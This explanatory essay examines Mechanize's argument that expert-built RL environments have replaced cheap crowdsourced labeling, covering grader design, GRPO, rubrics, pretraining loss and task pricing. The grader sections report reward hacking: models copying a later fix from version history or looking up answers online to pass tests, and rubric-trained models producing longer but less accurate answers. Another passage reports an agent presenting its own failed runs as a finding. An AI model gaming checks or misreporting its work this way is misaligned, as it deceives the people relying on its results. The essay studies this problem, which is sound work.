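# "Sweatshop data is over": Mechanize on the end of cheap crowdsourced labeling

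## What the essay claims and the evidence it gives

*Sweatshop data is over*, by Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), is a short essay on training material for AI models. The writers run Mechanize, a startup that sells such material. They argue that simple labels and examples, which low-skill workers produce in bulk, often for a few dollars an hour, no longer advance the best models. They say these models now need realistic software in which to practice whole jobs, and that building it takes full-time experts.

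The essay makes two claims, one about what improves the models of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI) and one about who does the work and on what terms. The first could be true even if the second is false, since a lab might badly need better practice software and still get it from professionals who bill by the hour.

### From labels to environments

A language model's training starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions. Cheap human labor helped teach models that habit, and it provided most of the training for older systems that recognized pictures or speech.

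The work took a few basic forms. A worker might look at a photograph and pick "bicycle" from a list. Training then made the model more likely to give that photograph that label, and with enough photographs, the model could label new ones. For a chatbot, a worker might write a sample answer to a common question, which the model learned to imitate. Or the worker might read two replies to the same question and mark the better one. A second model then learned to predict these choices, and engineers used its predictions as scores to adjust the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

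Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it make attempts and shifting it toward those that scored well. RLHF is already a kind of RL, and it relied on cheap rankings. The newer approach differs in what the model does during an attempt and in where the score comes from.

An RL environment is a software world in which the model can act, such as a code repository with working tools or a copy of an office application. It contains tasks, each with a prompt and a grader. Suppose the task is to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The model reads the files, runs the program, changes a few lines and runs it again until it stops. This complete attempt is called a rollout, and the grader scores it. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. The lab runs many rollouts of the same task, then updates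 the model to make the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Nobody has to write out the correct answer, so the model can find a solution that the task's author never considered. It can also find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or code that must pass tests, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

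### The company

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil came from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, and announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. Their stated aim was "the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They measured the market by total wages, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They also expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center". This probably explains why "Sweatshop data is over" focuses on an engineer who keeps servers running and barely covers scientific discovery.

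Mechanize describes a narrower business on its website. It builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI labs, but does not train models itself. It is starting with software engineering, and its long-term goal is still "all valuable work in the economy". Its investors include Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose own research on training data is discussed below.

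Mechanize sells the environments it describes as scarce. A lab manager who accepts that a shortage of good environments is holding everything else back will pay more for them, and an engineer who accepts it may want to work at Mechanize. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and people who build environments presumably know things about them that outsiders don't. But the essay also gives little evidence. It contains no measurements, only one comparison from the history of AI, one impression of a recent model and a complaint about coding tools.

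### The argument

Besiroglu and colleagues write that early models were simple, so teaching them the basics quickly turned them into useful assistants. "Sweatshop data", the essay's name for the cheap bulk material, was good enough for that, and it helped produce friendly chatbots, art generators and speech-to-text software. By mid-2025, they write, models had mastered the basics but were failing at running large software projects, debugging intricate systems without help, and solving problems that nobody had solved before.

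The essay's main example is the infrastructure engineer, who sets up and maintains the computers that run a company's software. It is easy to test whether a setup works under controlled conditions by starting it, sending a request and checking the reply. But most of the job is making the system work under other conditions. It has to keep running when a machine fails, grow when traffic grows and keep attackers out, and its settings must stay consistent through months of small changes. A grader that checks only the reply would give full marks to a design that stops working at the first hardware failure. A better environment might switch a machine off halfway through, or multiply the traffic, and score what happens next.

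The complaint about coding tools follows from this. The authors argue that labs had rewarded those tools mainly for code that passes simple tests, so the tools produced code that passes tests but causes trouble later. A March 2026 entry in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lends this some support. METR's researchers looked at code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source projects. The projects' maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

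Mechanize derives three changes from this diagnosis. The first is a shift from datasets to software. A model learns nothing more from a fixed label once it gets the label right, but Mechanize expects an interactive environment to stay useful as models improve, much as a good game holds the interest of players of very different skill. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of environments, since a model also learns nothing more from a particular task that it always passes.

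Mechanize next argues for replacing contractors with full-time staff. It rules out even highly skilled contractors who work "sporadically without sustained context", because a task that imitates months of work needs months of continuous attention from its builder. This is the least developed step in the essay. The claim may well be true of the people who design a large environment, but it is much less obviously true of the lawyer or accountant who tells them what good work looks like, which could perhaps be done in an afternoon.

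The third change is toward deep expertise. Mechanize writes that experts' tacit knowledge is "now the bottleneck to further AI progress", but a heading a few lines later names good RL environments as the bottleneck. The two claims are compatible if environments are seen as holding what experts know, but they imply different shortages. Labs should be looking for experienced professionals from every trade if knowledge is scarce, but for software engineers, whom Mechanize advertises for, if well-made environments are scarce.

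"Sweatshop data is over" also predicted that RLVR would enable models to prove theorems and solve hard puzzles but would then fall short, because the quality of most real work can't be marked correct or incorrect. No scoring script can determine whether a model would make an effective lawyer, for example. The first half of the forecast has held up very well. By November 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), referred in passing in *gw's Shortform* to the OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

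The picture of models that struggle with long tasks has gone out of date faster. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled every seven months on the older estimate and about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year, among models released in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) adds that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Better environments may have driven part of the improvement, but the trend alone doesn't show how much.

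### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that training data decides what a model becomes, and they support this by comparing two systems. AlphaGo Zero, presented by Google's DeepMind in 2017, played the board game Go at a superhuman level and did nothing else. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote essays and code and translated between languages. They write that AlphaGo Zero had used more computing power and that "the main difference was training data".

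The claim about computing power is less certain than it sounds. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master were the first models to pass 10²³ FLOP, using more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. GPT-3 passed the same mark three years later. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are therefore in the same class, but which used more depends on the estimate. A calculation in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* puts AlphaGo Zero near 2 × 10²³ FLOP, while OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 was about 3.1 × 10²³, which would mean GPT-3 used more. At least one other set of estimates ranks AlphaGo Zero first in training compute until August 2021.

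The gap is in any case smaller than the likely error. OpenAI said it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early survey of such figures. Besiroglu knows this literature first-hand because he co-wrote the study behind *Compute Trends*, a comparison with OpenAI's survey. The essay could safely have said "about as much compute", which is all its argument needs.

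It is less clear what the comparison supports. AlphaGo Zero did not train on expert games "or anything else human", as MIRI (2017), a research institute concerned with AI risk, put it, and it passed the human level after three days of play against itself. Training this way takes millions of games, according to *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a public reconstruction of the method. This is possible because Go can be simulated perfectly. The rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so another practice game takes only electricity and computer time.

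AlphaGo Zero learned by RL in an environment, the method the essay recommends, and needed no expert demonstrations. GPT-3 learned from a fixed dataset, the method the essay recommends moving away from. Its text came from a vast number of people who wrote for their own reasons, few of whom could have expected their writing to train a model. Read literally, the example counts against "software, not datasets". It also leaves out that a network that takes board positions as input and outputs moves could not have written an essay, whatever it was trained on.

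The case for breadth still holds, because a model that has practiced only one narrow task will do only that task. Mechanize could fairly reply that office work has no perfect simulator, so somebody has to build one, and that this requires experts. I think that is its best argument, but it rests on how office work differs from Go, and the example of GPT-3 doesn't strengthen it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), published a year later, gives better evidence for the slogan "What you train on matters". Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of the public model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel has invested in Mechanize, but the result gives the company's argument only limited support, because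 the gains came from wider web scraping and better filtering, with no experts writing tasks. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

### Was pretraining saturating?

The essay's urgency also depends on the claim that bigger pretraining runs no longer bring large gains. If they did, a lab could put off building environments. Besiroglu and colleagues write that many people had seen pretraining "already saturating". They cite GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, which they say was impressive but "didn't feel like a major generational leap" of the kind GPT-4 had been.

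That is an impression of a finished product. Sixteen months later there were numbers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability p that it assigned to the fourth, and takes −ln p. The average over a long text is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

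loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of predictions, and a lower score is better. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of one quarter scores 1.39 on that word, and one that gave it one half scores 0.69.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 published models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best base model gave to the right next piece of text grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second.

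For the period when the essay appeared, the chart supports its argument more than the headline figure suggests. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who watched OpenAI's products in July 2025 had reason to think that pretraining had stalled.

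GPT-4.5, the only model the essay offers as a sign of saturation, is a poor example because more pretraining did improve it, at least as measured by text prediction. It was larger than the models around it and was the exception to the flat stretch, predicting text clearly better than they did and about as well as GPT-5.5 did much later. The authors were unimpressed because they could feel little of this improvement when using it.

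gw argues that the flat stretch has a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with two years of accumulated research to draw on. If so, the bend in METR's curve is weak evidence of a new pace of progress. The flat stretch wouldn't support the saturation claim either, because OpenAI wouldn't have tested what further scaling could achieve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that loss fell over time for Anthropic's models, as it did for OpenAI's.

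The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code and concedes the sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase also says the chart may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces. But according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-4.5 already regarded the internal codebase as their best test because no model had trained on it.

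A more basic limit is that the chart plots loss against dates rather than computing power. Saturation strictly means that each further multiple of computing power yields less improvement than the last. Raschka, who believes that pretraining never plateaued, says he would still like to see the same plot with computing power along the bottom. Until a lab publishes one, it is fair to conclude that pretraining was still producing improvements in 2025, and that nobody outside the labs knows how much more computing power each improvement now takes.

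### What is left of the bottleneck

This is all consistent with the claim that environments matter, because pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the RL stage at all. The flat years are good evidence for RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 on as in the two years before. Labs turned to reasoning models and RL at roughly the time the pace changed.

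Ivanov tried to estimate the share in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the same index from its pretraining loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the pace (the 95 percent interval runs from 35 to 75 percent) came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the frontier labs' closed models.

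A factor responsible for half of progress matters a great deal, but it is hardly *the* bottleneck. Gains from "somewhere other than better pretraining" could also come from much besides environments, including larger RL runs, better training algorithms, and models that think for longer before they answer. I know of no published figure that isolates the contribution of well-built environments, let alone of environments that full-time experts built.

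Pachocki holds nearly the opposite view, that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Even if that goes too far, pretraining and RL depend on each other. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says that RL works much better on models with more pretraining. It cites open-source experiments and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs had scaled models up because the small ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If that is right, the pretraining gains of 2026 probably make each good environment more valuable, since a stronger model succeeds often enough at a hard task to learn from it.

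## How an expert-built training task works

A model can learn from a task only if it sometimes succeeds and the grader can identify its successes. Most of the work of building a task goes into meeting these two conditions. Mechanize describes that work in a guide for prospective employees, which compares a task to a take-home test for job applicants. The company has about 35 people, and a single engineer is responsible for each task from the first idea to the final checks.

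### From the idea to a working grader

The engineer starts by looking for something that the best current models do badly. Mechanize has found it more efficient to identify a particular weakness and build a task around it than to try things at random. New hires usually aim too low because they underestimate what a coding agent can do when it can try a fix, see the result and repeat many times. The company advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder. Ideally the task is hard in several ways at once, such as a difficult design problem in a codebase with its own strict conventions.

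Suppose the engineer chooses an online shop with pages in several languages and writes a prompt asking the model to add gift vouchers. The shop keeps the text of each page in separate translation files. A careful newcomer would notice this and put the new text there too, while a model may write the English text straight into the page. The prompt doesn't mention the translation files because the task partly measures whether the model notices them.

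The next step is to build the grader. Automatic tests can reliably buy a voucher, spend it and check the balance. But they only work if the code uses the details they expect, such as page addresses and field names, so the prompt must specify these, which leaves the model less to work out for itself. A rubric is more flexible because the model that applies it can check things like whether the code follows the project's conventions, but that model may score the same work differently on two readings. Mechanize therefore mixes tests and rubrics.

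The engineer then has strong models attempt the task and studies many of the rollouts with help from coding agents. The first version of the grader is rarely good enough. It may be inconsistent, miss part of what matters or be wrong, so the engineer fixes it, runs the models again and reads the new rollouts. A typical task takes about a week, most of it spent on this quality assurance. The finished task comes with an explanation of why the best models fail at it.

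That explanation has to separate the model's failures from the engineer's. Writing English words into a multilingual site is a fair failure, one that Mechanize says it likes to see. In one of its examples of an unfair failure, the prompt told the model to push its work "to the main branch when done". The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch of the copy. The grader checked only the original, which hadn't changed, and gave a score of zero. The code may have been excellent, but training on that score would have discouraged everything the model did in the attempt, including its good choices.

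A week is far less than the months of attention the essay called for, although the company expects tasks to grow until they need teams. The company also stresses a narrower skill than mastery of a trade. An engineer has to predict how a model will interpret a prompt, what it will overlook and where it will take shortcuts.

### How scores change the model

One widely used method of turning scores into changes to the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an "advantage", which is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

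advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

If 2 of 64 rollouts of the voucher task succeed and score 1, and the other 62 score 0, the mean score is 2/64, or 0.031, and the standard deviation is 0.174. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. A success therefore counts about 31 times as much as a failure, so a model can learn from a task it nearly always fails.

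If all 64 rollouts fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all of them succeed. Either way the model learns nothing, and the lab has wasted the computing time. The chance of getting at least one success depends steeply on the pass rate:

| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 rollouts | At least one success in 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
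| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |

These figures fit what practitioners told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for an Epoch AI newsletter. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, about 15 of every 16 groups of 64 rollouts would contain no successes, so the model would learn nothing from them.

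A task that no model passes may still be worth keeping, since a model can start passing it after training on easier ones. But the task may also be impossible, so one founder wanted proof that a person had solved it without seeing the answer. A lab might also drop a task once the model passes about 70 percent of the time. Rollouts would still differ plenty for GRPO to use, so the lab presumably drops the task because the computing time is more useful on harder ones.

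In its basic form, GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. If a model makes twenty pointless edits before it finds the fix, training reinforces those edits too, so the model can learn bad habits that the grader doesn't check for.

### Where graders fail

Coding tasks often start from a copy of a real project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's whole version history, it also contains the later fix. A model can find the commit (saved change) with the fix, copy it and pass every test, which earns full reward but teaches it little about debugging. One researcher gave Barber and Denain this example of reward hacking, and another in which a model looks up the solution online. Their interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task, even though models had become less prone to it. A builder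 can delete the later history or cut off internet access, but finding all the loopholes takes many rounds of checking.

Tasks in shopping or office work have a different weakness, because many of them run on copies of real websites and applications, and the copies can have bugs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes companies that hire developers abroad to rebuild the screens of sites such as the food delivery service DoorDash and sell the copies to labs. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone's approach is to "vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have an AI write it with little checking. If the checkout button on the copy sometimes fails, a model that did everything right gets a zero. If the button always fails in the same way, the model may learn a workaround for a fault that the real site doesn't have.

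Poor design is harder to catch because nothing visibly breaks. Many solutions can pass the same tests, and some will make the next change much harder. This is probably one reason maintainers would have refused about half of the passing changes in METR's study. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend a program, tracks how much the code's structure erodes and how wordy the code becomes. It finds that quality problems accumulate. A test that runs once, right after the work is done, can't detect this, but a grader could detect some of it if the task included the next change.

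### Rubrics outside mathematics and code

Much professional work has no tests at all, and there the rubric has to supply the whole score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The grading model decides yes or no on each one, and the score is

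score = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of bad criteria avoided) / total size of all weights

A rubric for a legal memo might give 5 points for naming the controlling case, 3 for stating the filing deadline and −2 for citing a case that doesn't exist. A memo that names the case, omits the deadline and cites no fake cases scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2, because it has no fake citations either. Partial credit helps GRPO because rollouts can differ in score even when none is fully right.

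A badly written rubric removes this benefit. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, point out that a vague question produces a vague rubric. Carelessly narrowing the question can introduce made-up references that no model can verify, so every answer fails and training gets no signal. They have a stronger model supply key points, which they use to rewrite each broad question as a concrete scenario. They then write criteria from the differences between the stronger model's answers and those of the model in training, and keep only the informative pairs of questions and rubrics. They conclude that this can make rubrics a practical complement to RLVR. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes an experiment in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

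Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a higher rubric score means a better answer. They trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, with another model as the grader. A panel of three stronger models that took no part in the training then checked the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A common error was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

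But a strong grader did not make the answers better overall. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less accurate and less relevant. This is likely because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9 percent punished errors or unwanted material, which are much harder to list in full than the things a good answer should contain.

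The experiment tests rubrics severely, but it doesn't fully test expert work. The model was small by 2026 standards, AI judges made the final comparison, and an automated pipeline produced the training rubrics, which experts might have written better. Still, in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, 76 percent of the weight also rewards including content, so expert authors only reduce the imbalance.

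*Open Rubric System* (2026) instead proposes comparing answers in pairs, using criteria that adapt to the answers, because scoring each answer separately on a fixed scale leaves training open to gaming. Whichever method works better, rubrics have clearly extended RL to tasks whose answers aren't simply right or wrong, but the resulting reward is much easier to game than a proof checker.

### Theorem provers and lawyers

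Besiroglu and colleagues predicted that RLVR would produce theorem provers but not models fit for open-ended work. In making that prediction, they set a demanding standard for a lawyer, who has to argue convincingly, put information in context and win in court.

The mathematical half of the prediction, which the Navier–Stokes solution bore out, was the safer half. Formal proofs suit RLVR almost perfectly because a program can check every step, however long or strange the argument. But easy checking doesn't guarantee that progress will be even across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

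For the other half, the best-known statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is an experiment the three ran with a larger group, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents were given six days and $3,000 in model credits to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

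Judgment seems to have been the agents' weak point. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weakly supported negative results as findings. AI reviewers had warned them of many of the faults, but the agents mostly just added caveats. They also stopped with more than half of the money unspent.

By contrast, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents could measure their progress by how well the trained model performed. Both projects were AI research, so the subject alone can't explain the difference in results. Having a score probably explains much of it.

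The claim that the gap is growing has less support. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have appeared since. Showing this growth requires repeated measurements of open-ended work, which Kapoor and colleagues were still planning in November 2026.

Other measurements show models improving at such work from a low level. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their own organization, such as planning research and designing graphics. The two best models met 65 percent of the rubric items on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those calling for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a discovery about the models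 it was testing. If an employee had handed in work at this level, every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still fell short of the standard for employees.

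Law is one of the eleven fields in GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that the best overall score rose from 12 to 19.3 percent during November 2026. They call the legal and financial tasks extremely difficult. By default, these tasks give no partial credit, so a model can do much of the work competently and still score low. People who use the models daily can have a much more favorable view of them. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with gaps that are no longer simple errors (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

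The prediction was right about the order of progress, with models much further along in proofs than in professional judgment. Its account of the cause is harder to judge, because no lab has published how much of the progress in open-ended work came from rubrics. That progress doesn't refute Besiroglu and colleagues, who accepted that better rewards would improve models further. A rubric for a memo also falls well short of their standard for a lawyer, since it can check whether an argument cites the right case but not whether a judge would accept the argument.

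### Long software projects

By June 2026, the essay's remark that models struggle with large software projects no longer held for every such project. O'Connell (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. This task is long but unusually well defined, because the original program determines what the new one should do.

Building a product as the requests come in is closer to ordinary work. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had nine models build 17 web products for a benchmark used at Replit, a company whose customers create software by instructing an agent. The models added features through 241 requests, and an agent then tested the resulting products in a browser, following 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of the builds. Most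 of the gap arises because a fully working product must pass all of its plans, about 32 on average. A model that passed each plan independently 98 percent of the time would pass all 32 in only 52 percent of builds. Reliability is improving fast, however. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public part of the benchmark rose from 3 to 53 percent.

Models do much worse when each stage is a substantial engineering job. In *Multi-step SWE*, Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. Every request would take hours, and the model had to build on its own earlier code, so early design mistakes carried over. The best model solved 18.5 percent of the tasks, and 38 tasks went unsolved by all nine. Many of those 38 would probably fall below the pass rate that RL needs if they were used as all-or-nothing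 training tasks. A lab could get a signal from them sooner by scoring each request separately, but this would also reward early steps that pass their own tests and cause trouble in later requests.

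## What a task is worth, and whether it can be generated automatically

About five weeks after publishing "Sweatshop data is over", Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that within about a year labs would spend a few thousand dollars on each task used to train their flagship models. That would pay for a week of an engineer's time per task. The case for spending that much is much weaker if software can produce equally good tasks for a few dollars, and by late 2026 several AI developers were generating thousands of tasks automatically.

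### The $2,400 calculation

The forecast starts from the computing that a task uses up, which depends on the length of the rollouts. Developers measure length in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Erdil and colleagues put the average rollout in frontier training at about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. They expected half a million a year later, because Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI then charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. One group of 64 rollouts then costs

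500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

Labs use a task in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. With 100,000 tokens instead, the lifetime total is $480. This matches the essay's claim that labs spending much less than about $500 on a task were already being inefficient in 2025.

The $15 is the most doubtful number. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, since a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. That holds if the lab has to turn customers away, but a lab with idle chips gives up no sales. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that RL on a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in computing. In the comments, he adds that customer prices can easily be three times what companies pay for compute, which would cut the $2,400 to $800.

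But the figure would be higher if the calculation included the computing that updates the model after the rollouts. Some rollouts are also much longer than it assumes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) suggests that the hardest tasks may need over a million output tokens per attempt, which would double the total to $4,800. If the grader reports only success or failure, each of those attempts gives the model at most one bit of information. A faulty grader can make that bit misleading, so a lab has reason to care about quality even if compute costs much less than Mechanize assumed.

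### What labs pay

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to interviews Barber and Denain published in January 2026. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a sale that lets the vendor supply other labs.

The environment can cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks. If each is used for 200, the website copy adds $100 per task and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

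Later prices come mostly from China. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November article on the country's data companies, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420, at about seven yuan to the dollar) for a record of how someone used an application. A record of a complete piece of work could sell for around 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). These records may not include a grader, so they aren't quite the same product as an RL task.

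In January 2026, with seven months left to run, the forecast therefore looks too high for a typical task and about right for the expensive end of the market. Greenblatt had expected average spending to be a tenth of the forecast or less. That would mean a few hundred dollars, which is also within the range that Barber and Denain found. Mechanize spends a week on a task, which suggests that its own prices are higher. Even an engineer who cost only $200,000 a year would cost about $4,000 a week, so the company must either charge more than $2,000 or sell the same task to several labs.

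### How much a lab should spend

Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complementary: if a lab spends far too little on one, it wastes much of what it spends on the other. They say using cheap tasks in an expensive training run would be "like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari". This is a good reason to spend more on each task as compute per task gets more expensive, but it doesn't show that the two amounts should be similar.

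A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, makes the difference clear. Suppose a lab spends d dollars on building each task and c dollars on the computing to train with it. Suppose also that the value of a task grows as dᵃ, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much extra spending improves a task. A fixed budget buys fewer tasks as d + c rises, so the lab gets the most for its money by maximizing

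dᵃ / (d + c)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a(d + c) = d, and therefore

d = ac / (1 − a)

The best d rises in proportion to c, as Mechanize argued. But the ratio between them depends on a, which is also the share of the total that should go to building tasks.

| a | Gain in value from doubling d | Best d if c = $2,400 | Best d if c = $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | $267 | $89 |
| 0.25 | 19% | $800 | $267 |
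| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 | $800 |
| 0.6 | 52% | $3,600 | $1,200 |

No lab has published a measurement of a, and market prices don't determine it. With c at $2,400, a price of $200 would be right if a were 0.08, and $2,000 if a were 0.45. Greenblatt expects labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, which corresponds to an a of 0.09. He expects this because he thinks labs can scale up their purchases of compute much faster than their purchases of good environments. If so, low spending reflects a shortage of supply and is weak evidence of how much quality is worth.

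The model probably understates the case for a minimum standard. It has value rising smoothly from zero, but a task with a broken grader can make the AI trained on it worse. It also relies on the assumption, shared by Erdil and colleagues, that better tasks cost more. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5 percent of the delivery was careful work and the rest was filler. Buyers have responded by running ablations, which compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. A lab that ran such tests on tasks of different prices could estimate *a* for itself.

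### Ten thousand years of practice

Two months before the price forecast, the founders argued that RL would need far more material than anyone could write by hand. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expected labs to train models on thousands of varied environments so that they would pick up new tasks quickly, as GPT-3 did after training on varied text.

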